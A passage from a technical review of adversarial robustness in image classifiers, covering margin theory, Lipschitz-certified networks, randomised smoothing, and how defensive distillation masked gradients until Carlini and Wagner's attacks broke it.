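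Wu and Yu trained a logistic regression without a penalty to tell the 0s from the 1s in MNIST, which a linear classifier can separate perfectly. As the theory predicts, the smallest distance from an example to the boundary kept growing towards that of the hard-margin SVM. The average distance fell sharply at first and kept falling after the training error had reached 0. Test accuracy did not worsen, so they rule out overfitting as the cause. By Tanay and Griffin's formula, the average can fall only if the boundary tilts away from its best angle to the line between the class means. Here it tilted to increase the distance to the few nearest examples.

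Wu and Yu found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 in a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. For the two nonlinear networks, they could only estimate distances, by dividing logit differences by the largest gradient they found at random points near each image.

The next experiment combined a loss term that rewards a larger average margin at the last layer with a penalty that limits how much each layer can amplify changes in its input. In a fully connected MNIST network, the estimated average margin rose from 0.80 to 1.41. Robust accuracy under PGD at a Euclidean limit of 1.5 rose from 15.8% to 62.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.0%. The penalty alone gave a robust accuracy of 60.6%, so it accounted for most of the gain.

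Wu and Yu's results for a convolutional MNIST network are harder to trust. After standard training, the network's accuracy under attack fell only from 90.5% to 87.5% when the limit on the size of the change doubled from 1.0 to 2.0. If 87.5% of the images really withstood changes of size 2.0, the average margin would be at least 1.75, but they estimated it at 1.01. Either the estimate is far too low or the attack stalled before finding adversarial examples that exist.

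### Losses with a finite target

Wang and Loog argue that a network that already separates the classes can lower its loss further by moving the boundary away from the nearest examples or by making the probabilities steeper. In their account, larger weights make softmax probabilities steeper, so the probabilities soon approach 1 and the gradients vanish. A boundary that passes close to some examples then hardly moves. With softRmax, the logits have to stay near the unit vectors, so the network cannot keep enlarging its weights and has to widen the margin. They illustrate this with two toy datasets in the plane, one linearly separable and one made of two interlocking crescents. In both, the softRmax boundary ends up further from the nearest points than the softmax boundary does.

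The account of softmax agrees with the theory for any realistic length of training, but not in the limit, where the boundary of a linear classifier reaches the widest margin. The account of softRmax needs a qualification, because its loss restrains the logits of the training examples, not the weights. If two examples from different classes lie a distance δ apart, the difference between their classes' logits has to change by 2 from one example to the other. The difference between the two weight vectors then has length at least 2/δ, which is large when δ is small.

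Squared loss, the squared distance between the logits and the correct class's unit vector, has the same finite target as softRmax's cross-entropy. The other K − 1 unit vectors are all at a squared distance of 2 from the correct one, so near that target the cross-entropy is approximately (K − 1)/2 times the squared loss.

Both losses lead to identical weights if a linear layer starts from zero weights, its training inputs are linearly independent, and training reaches a loss of 0. Linear independence requires each input to have at least as many values as there are training examples. Gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and exactly one combination of these inputs gives every example its unit vector, so training with either loss must find that combination.

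With two classes and a logit margin of exactly 1, every training example lies at distance 1/‖v‖ from the boundary, where v is the difference between the two weight vectors. The hard-margin SVM finds the shortest v for which every logit margin is *at least* 1. Requiring a margin of exactly 1 is stricter, so it can never give a shorter v. In this setting, softRmax therefore cannot achieve a wider margin than the solution that softmax approaches in the limit. It can only have an advantage in finite time, because it reaches its end point without needing the weights to keep growing.

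The two finite-target losses differ when the layer cannot fit all the examples exactly. If class A has one example at −1 on a line and class B has two, at 1 and 10, the widest-margin boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from the nearest examples. Squared loss penalises the example at 10 for a score that is too high, which moves the boundary to 0.69, only 0.31 from the example at 1. With softRmax, a correctly classified example in a two-class problem never has a loss above ln 2, and its effect on the boundary weakens with distance. The softRmax loss is lowest with the boundary at about 0.02, which gives almost the widest possible margin.

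Finite targets also change what weight decay does. When the logit margin is fixed at 1, a shorter v always means a wider margin, so weight decay acts on the margin directly. With softmax, the logit margin has no fixed value, and the weights can shrink without moving the boundary.

### Margins in parameter space

Lyu and Li extended the theory of implicit bias to some deep networks. Their theorem requires homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, state it for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes and a logistic or exponential loss. Once the loss is low enough that every training example has the correct label, gradient descent with infinitely small steps moves the weights θ towards a direction that satisfies the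 first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to a score of at least 1, on the correct side, for every training example.

These conditions hold at the best solution but can also hold elsewhere. *Position* (2026), an essay on the role of ideas in machine-learning research, reports that in Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, a smoothed margin relative to the weights kept growing. Many networks are trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar bias for Adam, but also a 2025 result that the bias can change when training goes through small batches in a fixed order.

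The margin in this theorem is a score relative to the size of *all* the weights. In a linear layer without a bias, it equals the distance to the boundary, but in a deeper network the two can differ greatly.

If 100 training inputs have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, with 50 in each class, a network with two ReLU units can classify them by using the sum of each class's inputs as one unit's weights. The score is the class A unit's output minus the class B unit's output, so it is 1 for every training example in class A and −1 for every one in class B. But an attacker can subtract a little of every input in an example's own class and add a little of every input in the other class. Each of these changes moves the score toward zero, and together they reach the boundary with a total change of length 0.1.

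A network with one ReLU unit per training example can be much more robust. If each unit responds only to inputs that overlap with its own example by more than one half, the smallest change that reaches the boundary has length 0.5. This network's squared weights sum to about 447, compared with 28 for the network with two units, even when the weights in each are divided between the layers to make the sum as small as possible. Preferring small weights at a given score therefore favours the two-unit network, which is five times easier to attack.

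Such conflicts also arise in trained networks. Smorodinsky et al. cite proofs by Frei et al. and Melamed et al. that, in some settings, gradient descent with infinitely small steps leads to solutions that do not maximize the distance to the boundary.

Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a case without this conflict. They trained a network with two ReLU units on two examples, at −1 and 1 on a line. The best boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all starting weights the distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln(t), where t is training time. With a common initialization, the boundary starts at 0, moves away during training, and then slowly returns. In 2,368 of 10,000 simulated runs, the network learned to classify both points. About a tenth of these successful runs would need more than 10^40 steps to come within 0.01 of the best margin.

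Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitive and expect larger networks to do no better, but the shortfall in their example can be small. For a certain range of starting weights, they prove that after t steps of size η the boundary is still at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) away from 0. After a million steps of size 0.05, this lower bound is about 0.012, compared with a best margin of 1. Slow progress over the last few percent of the margin cannot explain why undefended image classifiers fail on nearly every attacked image.

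### Batch normalisation and weight scale

Most modern image classifiers use batch normalisation between layers, which weakens the direct effect of weight size. For each feature, it subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. If all the weights that produce a feature become ten times as large, so do its values, mean and standard deviation, and the normalised result stays the same. Weight decay on these weights therefore doesn't make the network's function flatter.

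The size of weights that are followed by normalisation doesn't change the network's output, but it still affects training. When these weights are ten times as large, their gradient is a tenth as large, so a step at the same learning rate turns their direction only a hundredth as far. Weight decay keeps them small, so each step turns them further, much as a higher learning rate would. The last layer usually has no normalisation after it, so weight decay on that layer still limits the scale of the logits.

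### Weight decay in standard training

Guo and Zhang's survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) states that weight decay does not enlarge the margins of nonlinear deep networks, unlike those of SVMs. Later work gives some indirect reasons to expect an effect. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures how densely a network's linear regions are packed around the data. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small set of photographs), this density drops late in training while robustness to adversarial examples improves. In a two-layer MNIST network, the drop came earlier with stronger weight decay. These results link weight decay to robustness only through correlations with the density of linear regions.

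Weight decay may also affect the margin indirectly, through curvature. In ordinary training, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights tends to rise until the training steps oscillate. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that weight decay slows this rise. In convolutional networks it damped the oscillations, and in fully connected ones the curvature settled well below the level theory predicts. If lower curvature with respect to the weights came with lower curvature with respect to the image, attacks might need to change the image more.

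Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, argue that the two kinds of curvature do rise and fall together. To measure robustness directly, they trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and varied the weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01. They then attacked 1,000 test images at 8/255 in the maximum norm, using adversarial examples transferred from ten substitute networks and, separately, Square Attack with 500 queries per image.

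Zimmer and Karame conclude that stronger weight decay helps against query-based attacks, whereas weaker decay helps against transfer attacks. The evidence for the first claim is weak. In ensembles, which average the logits of several networks, robust accuracy against Square Attack fluctuated between 36% and 42% over nearly the whole range of weight decay. It varied more, between 32% and 46%, when each network was trained on a different part of the data.

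The effect on transfer attacks was larger. With very weak decay, ensembles trained on the full data reached a robust accuracy of about 27%, and those trained on separate parts of it reached 65%, with a clean accuracy of 77%. A single network with the default settings scored 0%. Zimmer and Karame attribute the gain to the target having high curvature and the substitutes low curvature, which makes their gradients point in different directions. The ten substitutes all had default settings, so an attacker who trained substitutes with equally weak decay might succeed more often. The gain is also weak evidence about the input margin, because the target may still have adversarial examples that transfer attacks don't find.

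Zimmer and Karame tuned learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size together, which raised a single network's robust accuracy to 51% against transfer attacks and 30% against query-based attacks. The averages over all the settings they tried were 8% and 28%. Adversarially trained networks reached 69% and 68% in the same comparison. Zimmer and Karame did not run a white-box attack on the tuned networks, and they limited the query-based attack to 500 queries, a tenth of what AutoAttack allows for Square Attack.

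## Lipschitz limits and certified stability of predictions

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the label of a particular image. A failed attack is only weak evidence of this, because a stronger attack may still succeed. A certificate requires a limit on how quickly the logits can change, and neither a conservative output function nor ordinary weight decay guarantees a useful limit.

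### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

Suppose the logits have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant L, so that a perturbation of length ε moves the logit vector by at most Lε. The logit margin shrinks fastest when the correct logit falls while the strongest rival rises. If the correct logit falls by a and the rival rises by b, then a² + b² is at most (Lε)². The lost margin, a + b, is largest when a and b are equal, and then it is √2 · Lε. The label therefore cannot change as long as

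ε < logit margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) and used it to certify deep networks. With L = 1 and a logit margin of 0.5, the safe radius is 0.354. They leave softmax out of the calculation because it doesn't change the order of the logits. In a two-class problem, a margin of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.62 at temperature 1 and 0.99 at temperature 0.1, but the radius is 0.354 in both cases. Treating the division by 0.1 as part of the network doesn't change the radius, because it multiplies both the margin and L by 10.

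The certificate also holds for a network trained with softRmax. At the target margin of 1, the radius is 0.71/L. SoftRmax's loss sets no upper limit on L and pushes it up when examples from different classes lie close together, as it does with the weights of a linear layer. To reach the target margin on two such examples a distance δ apart, the network needs an L of at least √2/δ. The certified radius is then at most δ/2, which is also the largest radius any classifier could achieve for both examples.

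The constant in the certificate depends on the norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, sets up the certificate for general norms. If L is measured in the maximum norm, each of the two logits can move by the full Lε, so the constant is 2 instead of √2. A Euclidean certificate also gives limited protection in the maximum norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual limit, produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, so a Euclidean certificate rules out every attack within that limit only if its radius is above 1.74.

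### How loose the bound can be

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network takes far too long, so Tsuzuku and colleagues compute an upper bound layer by layer. They multiply the constants of consecutive layers and add the constants of branches whose outputs are summed. Batch normalisation also affects the bound, because dividing a feature by a small standard deviation amplifies it.

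The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants usually overestimates how much a network can stretch a perturbation, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. In a small network trained in the ordinary way on 784-pixel images, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the smallest successful perturbations found by an attack had a median length of 0.97. Tsuzuku and colleagues attributed most of this eighty-fold gap to the product, which was about 40 times larger than their estimate of the network's true Lipschitz constant.

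They then trained the network to have a larger certified radius by adding √2 · cL to every logit except the correct one during training, where c is the desired radius. The loss is then low only if the margin exceeds this added amount, so the network has to raise the margin, lower L or do both. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, so more than half of the test images were provably safe from perturbations of the size that had typically fooled the ordinary network.

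The gain was smaller in a 16-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, where the median certified radius was just above 0.029. Accuracy under an attack with perturbations of length 0.5 was 55.1%, compared with 21.0% for a network trained with weight decay, while clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. The 55.1% is not certified, because 0.5 is far beyond the certified radius of a typical image. The attack used 100 iterations without random restarts, so a stronger one might lower that figure.

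### Limits on the probabilities

A Lipschitz constant for the logits also limits how much the probabilities can change. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2 in every p-norm, including the Euclidean and maximum norms. Many earlier papers had assumed 1, and at least one had reported 1/4.

The proof bounds the derivatives of the probabilities. When logit i rises, its own probability p_i rises at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), and every other probability p_j falls at the rate p_i p_j. The absolute values of these rates sum to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is never more than 1/2. This gives a limit of 1/2 for both the maximum norm and the sum of absolute values, and a standard inequality extends it to the norms in between. The value 1/4 is the steepest slope of one probability when only its own logit changes, so it is too small to limit the change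 in the whole vector.

Dividing the logits by a temperature T divides the constant by T as well. For a network with constant L, an input change of length ε therefore moves the probability vector by at most

Lε / (2T)

in Euclidean length. A single probability can change by at most 0.354 · Lε/T, because the other probabilities must change by the same total in the opposite direction. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.035 at temperature 1 and 0.35 at temperature 0.1.

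This limit certifies a smaller radius for the label than the logits do. In the two-class example with a margin of 0.5, the top probability exceeds the other by 0.245 at temperature 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues' formula, applied to the probabilities with a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, gives a radius of 0.346. At temperature 0.1 the gap grows to 0.987, but the constant rises to 5, so the radius drops to 0.14. The true radius is at least 0.354 at both temperatures.

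For two classes, softRmax has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 2, four times that of softmax, because it is steep between the two unit vectors. The layers before softRmax would therefore need a Lipschitz constant L one quarter as large to guarantee equally stable probabilities.

### Keeping the constant small

A weight matrix's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Weight decay controls this norm only loosely because it penalizes the sum of the squared entries. For example, a 100-by-100 identity matrix and a matrix whose only nonzero entry is 10 both have squared entries that sum to 100, but their spectral norms are 1 and 10.

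Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. To estimate the norm, software repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. One round per training step is usually enough because the weights change slowly. A related method adds the spectral norm to the loss as a penalty.

Limiting how much each layer can stretch its input does not stop the layer from shrinking it in some directions. After many layers, the logits may then vary much less than the bound allows, which makes the margins and certificates small. Parseval networks, which Cissé and co-authors proposed in 2017, counter this by pushing the rows of each weight matrix towards length 1 and right angles to each other.

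In Tsuzuku and colleagues' test on house numbers, neither Parseval networks nor the spectral penalty did much better than weight decay. At a perturbation length of 0.5, accuracy was 17.9% with Parseval networks, 20.4% with the spectral penalty and 21.0% with weight decay. They point out that the batch normalisation in these networks can undo a limit on the weights, whereas their own method includes the normalisation in L.

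Later networks use exactly orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that the product of the layers' constants can then be a tight bound on the network's constant. One way to construct an orthogonal matrix is the Cayley transform, which takes a matrix A whose transpose is −A and computes (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). In two dimensions, the result is a rotation. Prach and Lampert's AOL layer (2022) instead rescales an ordinary weight matrix so that its constant cannot exceed 1, and training brings the matrix close to orthogonal.

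ReLU activations between orthogonal layers lose some of the length that those layers preserve. Hu and colleagues replace ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the others unchanged. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) leaves them out.

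GloRo nets, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, build certification into the output layer by adding an extra class. Its logit is the highest that any other class could reach, relative to the top class, within a chosen radius ε of the image. If the extra class has the highest logit, the network reports that it cannot certify the image. Training treats this output as an error, so the network learns larger certified margins.

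### Temperature during training

An ordinary network can offset a change in training temperature by rescaling its logits. A network whose Lipschitz constant L cannot exceed 1 cannot do this, so the temperature affects where the decision boundary goes. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as enlarging the weights in logistic regression, in that only the examples near the boundary still have much influence on training.

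Suppose ten examples of class A lie at 0 on a line and one example of class B lies at 0.2. A classifier computes a score that can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and a positive score means class B. At temperature 1, the boundary that minimizes the logistic loss is at 2.32. The classifier gets the class A examples right, with a certified radius of 2.32, but gets the class B example wrong. At temperature 0.01, the best boundary is at 0.11. The classifier gets all eleven examples right, but the certified radii are only about 0.11 for class A and 0.09 for class B.

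A higher training temperature thus favours large margins on typical examples at the expense of difficult ones. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, credit Béthune and co-authors (2022) with showing how margins and Lipschitz continuity both involve a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

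Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably still labels correctly under any change within a given radius. Hu and colleagues compared their network, LipNeXt, with earlier networks, including BRONet (Lai et al., 2025), on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Synthetic data means additional training images generated by a diffusion model.

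| Network | Synthetic data | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026), 64 million weights | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026), 256 million weights | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet (2025) | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026), 512 million weights | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

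Without synthetic data, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.42, but its clean accuracy is ten points below BRONet's. A higher training temperature would produce this kind of trade-off, although the networks also differ in their layers and size. Synthetic data raised BRONet's certified accuracy at that radius by 12 points, far more than switching from BRONet to LipNeXt did.

Results on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, are much lower. LipNeXt with two billion weights has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. BRONet with synthetic data reaches 40.7%. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an older network with only 51 million weights. Hu and colleagues found that LipNeXt kept improving as it got larger, so size probably accounts for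 part of this difference.

### Randomised smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading methods for Euclidean certificates. Smoothing works with any base classifier, including one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the now standard version in 2019. It takes the base classifier's most frequent label over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If that label has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, it cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

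σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, which gives a radius of 0.32 when σ = 0.25. With the same σ, the radius is 0.58 at p = 0.99.

The formula comes from the worst-case base classifier, which has a flat boundary. If the boundary lies at a distance r from the image, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(r/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for r gives the formula. For any other base classifier with the same p, the smoothed label stays the same out to at least distance r.

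Smoothing also limits the Lipschitz constant, since averaging over noise removes sharp changes. The smoothed probability of a class can change by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance, or 1.6 for σ = 0.25. In a two-class problem with p = 0.9, this limit gives a radius of 0.25, compared with the standard radius of 0.32. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the standard radius grows without limit as p approaches 1, whereas the radius from a fixed Lipschitz constant grows only linearly.

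In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from a sample. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, that bound is only 0.99993, with a one-in-a-thousand risk of error. With σ = 0.25, this limits the radius to about 0.95. More noise raises the limit but also makes the images harder to classify.

The sampling is slow. Delattre and colleagues report about 7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for 100,000 copies, while *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that a Lipschitz network provides its certificate in a single forward pass. But smoothing can use strong pretrained networks. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, the best smoothed classifier in Delattre and colleagues' experiments certified 53.9% of the images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. Unlike a Lipschitz certificate, each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being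 wrong.

### The output function inside a smoothed classifier

If smoothing counts labels, the base classifier's output function has no effect as long as it preserves the order of the logits. If smoothing averages probabilities, the output function can change the smoothed label even when the weights are fixed. For example, suppose three noisy copies of a picture have logit margins of 0.5, 0.5 and −4 for cat over dog. A majority vote gives "cat". With softmax at temperature 1, the probabilities of cat are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.02, which average 0.42, so the smoothed label is "dog".

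Delattre and colleagues compared three output functions for this purpose. Hardmax gives the largest logit a probability of 1, so averaging its outputs amounts to a vote. Softmax spreads the probability over all classes. Sparsemax chooses the probability vector closest to the logits in Euclidean distance, and can give some classes a probability of exactly 0. For the cat picture at temperature 4, with scaled logits of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while softmax gives 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23.

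The certified radius grows with the gap between the top two average probabilities, and hardmax makes this gap as wide as possible on each copy. But hardmax can also make the copies disagree more. If a probability varies slightly around one half, hardmax turns it into zeros and ones, which gives the highest possible variance. Higher variance requires a larger safety deduction from the estimated average. With the inequality that Delattre and colleagues use, 10,000 copies and a risk of one in a thousand, the deduction is about 0.021 at a variance of 0.25 and 0.006 at a variance of 0.01. A small Lipschitz constant also helps here because it limits how much the noise can change the output.

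Their procedure does not change the network's weights. For each image, it first draws a small set of noisy copies and tries each of the three functions at 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50. It picks the function and temperature that give the largest radius after the deduction, then computes the certificate from a fresh set of noisy copies. They compared this procedure with a smoothed classifier that counted votes and used the same base network. For each radius, the table gives the best certified accuracy over three noise levels.

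| Data and method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, votes | 86.7 | 58.3 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen output function | 88.5 | 60.2 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, votes | 79.9 | 69.6 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet, chosen output function | 80.7 | 69.8 | 53.9 |

The gains are larger when the noise is stronger and the votes are closer. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 33.1% to 43.2%. But weaker noise gives better results at that radius with either method, so the gain in the table is only two points.

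Each certificate covers the smoothed classifier only with the output function and temperature chosen for the original image. If an attacker changes the image, the procedure may choose another combination, which can give a different label, as in the cat example. The reported radii therefore do not fully certify the procedure as it would be used in practice. Using the same function and temperature for all images, chosen in advance, would fix this problem but probably lose some of the gain.

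Delattre and colleagues also combined smoothing with a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 5. They proved that, at the best noise level, the combined limit on the smoothed classifier's constant is 21% lower than either limit alone, which makes the certified radius about 26% larger. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, the Lipschitz constant alone certified 27.2% of the images, smoothing alone certified 28.2%, and the two together certified 39.1%.

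## Temperature, saturated outputs and misleading gradients

Changing the temperature of a trained network does not affect its predicted labels or the smallest perturbation that would change them, but it can determine whether an attack succeeds. Most gradient attacks try to increase the cross-entropy loss, and the gradient of that loss almost vanishes when the network gives its predicted label a probability close to 1. Most of the reported robustness of at least two defences that train at a high temperature comes from this effect.

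### How certainty removes the gradient

With softmax, the cross-entropy loss is J = −z_c + ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), where c is the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is therefore

∂J/∂z_k = p_k − y_k,

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. For the cat picture with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the three derivatives are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. To find the gradient for a pixel, software multiplies each derivative by the rate at which that logit changes with the pixel, and adds the products.

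If all the logits are ten times as large, the derivatives for cat and dog shrink to about two billionths. This alone barely weakens FGSM or maximum-norm PGD, because both use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. The main change is that the attack now pushes almost entirely toward dog, the strongest rival, rather than truck.

Gradient attacks run into problems when the computer rounds the derivatives to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for neural networks, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the others by about 17. The derivative for that class is then 0, so the attack still raises the other logits but no longer lowers the correct one. When the gap reaches between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware treats very small numbers, the other classes' probabilities also round to zero. This makes the whole gradient zero, so the attack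 leaves the image unchanged.

A targeted attack, which aims for one chosen wrong class, avoids this problem. It lowers the cross-entropy loss for the target class, so y_k is 1 for that class. If the network assigns a probability of 1 to cat and the target is dog, the derivatives are 1 for cat, −1 for dog and 0 for truck. This is the gradient of the cat logit minus the dog logit, and it stays the same however high the network's confidence is.

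Rounding also hides information from anyone who reads the probabilities. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, altered a photograph of an arctic fox until a ResNet-50 network classified it as a radio. Three versions had top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, and softmax gave all three a probability of 1. The highest logit for any genuine image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, so anyone checking the logits could have identified the altered images.

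### Training at one temperature and running at another

Training at temperature T divides the logits by T before the softmax, so the network has to learn logit gaps about T times as large to reach the same loss as a network trained at temperature 1. If its user then sets the temperature back to 1, the softmax receives the enlarged gaps directly.

Suppose the correct logit leads by 7 after division by the temperature T, which gives a probability of 0.999 with two classes. At T = 100 the undivided lead is 700, and the other class's probability at temperature 1 is about 10^−304. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the gradient rounds to zero. In 64-bit arithmetic the gradient would still be nonzero, with a usable sign. An attacker can also restore the gradient by dividing the logits by 100 again.

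### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used this combination of temperatures in defensive distillation, a method they introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one, but in their version both networks are the same size. The first network trains at a high temperature on ordinary labels. The second trains at the same temperature on the first network's probabilities, then runs at temperature 1.

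Papernot and colleagues wanted to make the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces every derivative of the probabilities with respect to the pixels. Their intuition was that the weights would keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they wrote that this needed further formal analysis. But the logits change during training. If training at temperature T makes them T times as large, the probabilities at temperature 1 are flat almost everywhere and T times as steep at the boundary.

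Papernot and colleagues used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It chooses the pixels using the network's derivatives and stops after 112 changes if it has not succeeded. For each of 100 test images, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the percentage of these 900 attempts that succeeded.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
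|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| 10 | 6.78 | 47.56 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. A separate report, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), found that the defence also worked against FGSM.

Papernot and colleagues measured smaller gradients in distilled networks and took this as evidence that the networks were smoother. On CIFAR-10, the mean gradient was below 10^−40 for 8 of the 10,000 test images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. They computed these gradients in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10^−38, so for most images the attack had almost no usable gradient information on the distilled network.

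### How Carlini and Wagner reversed the result

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the ten logits on MNIST summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a network distilled at T = 100. The sum grew by a factor of 83, close to the expected 100.

Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack to divide the logits by T before softmax, so the gradients no longer vanished, and to use a simpler rule for picking pixels. Against the distilled network, it reached the target class for 96.4% of the images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They note that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to the distilled network, but the results don't suggest that distillation helped.

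Using the logits instead of the probabilities is not enough. An earlier version of the pixel attack did this and still failed on distilled networks because it treated changes in all logits as equally important, a flaw that larger logits made worse. For example, it would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel added 15 to the logit of a class that had no chance of being predicted.

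In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner looked for a better function to optimise. Their attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a function f that reaches zero when the attack succeeds. They compared seven choices of f, and cross-entropy was the worst. The average gradient of the cross-entropy function was about a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest... adversarial example, roughly 2^−20 against 2^−1, so no single constant could balance it against the size of the perturbation along the whole path. One of the best choices uses the logits directly:

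f = max(largest other logit − target logit, 0).

With this function, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every distilled network in all three norms they tested. On MNIST, the average distance to an adversarial example was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with training temperature between 1 and 100. They conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, the mean Euclidean distance for an average target class rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with distillation, so distillation may have moved some boundaries there.

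Transfer attacks also worked. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and required the wrong class to lead by a chosen logit margin. At a margin of 40, all of them fooled the distilled network. Between two ordinary networks, a margin of about 20 was enough.

Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM effective again, and this remained unexplained. It doesn't show that the distilled networks were robust, because FGSM takes only one step and the iterative attacks always succeeded. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Papernot and co-authors later extended their method to deal with its numerical instabilities.

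### Signs of gradient masking

Defensive distillation became a standard example of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and new attacks broke six completely and the seventh partially. Some of the seven randomly changed the input or used non-differentiable operations. Athalye and colleagues also list numerical instability as a cause of misleading gradients, and they stress that a defence can mask gradients by accident.

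They give five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to improve the perturbation, so it has probably got stuck.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything the other can.
- An attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation, when it could replace the whole image.
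- Random sampling within the allowed limit, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger limit does not increase the success rate.

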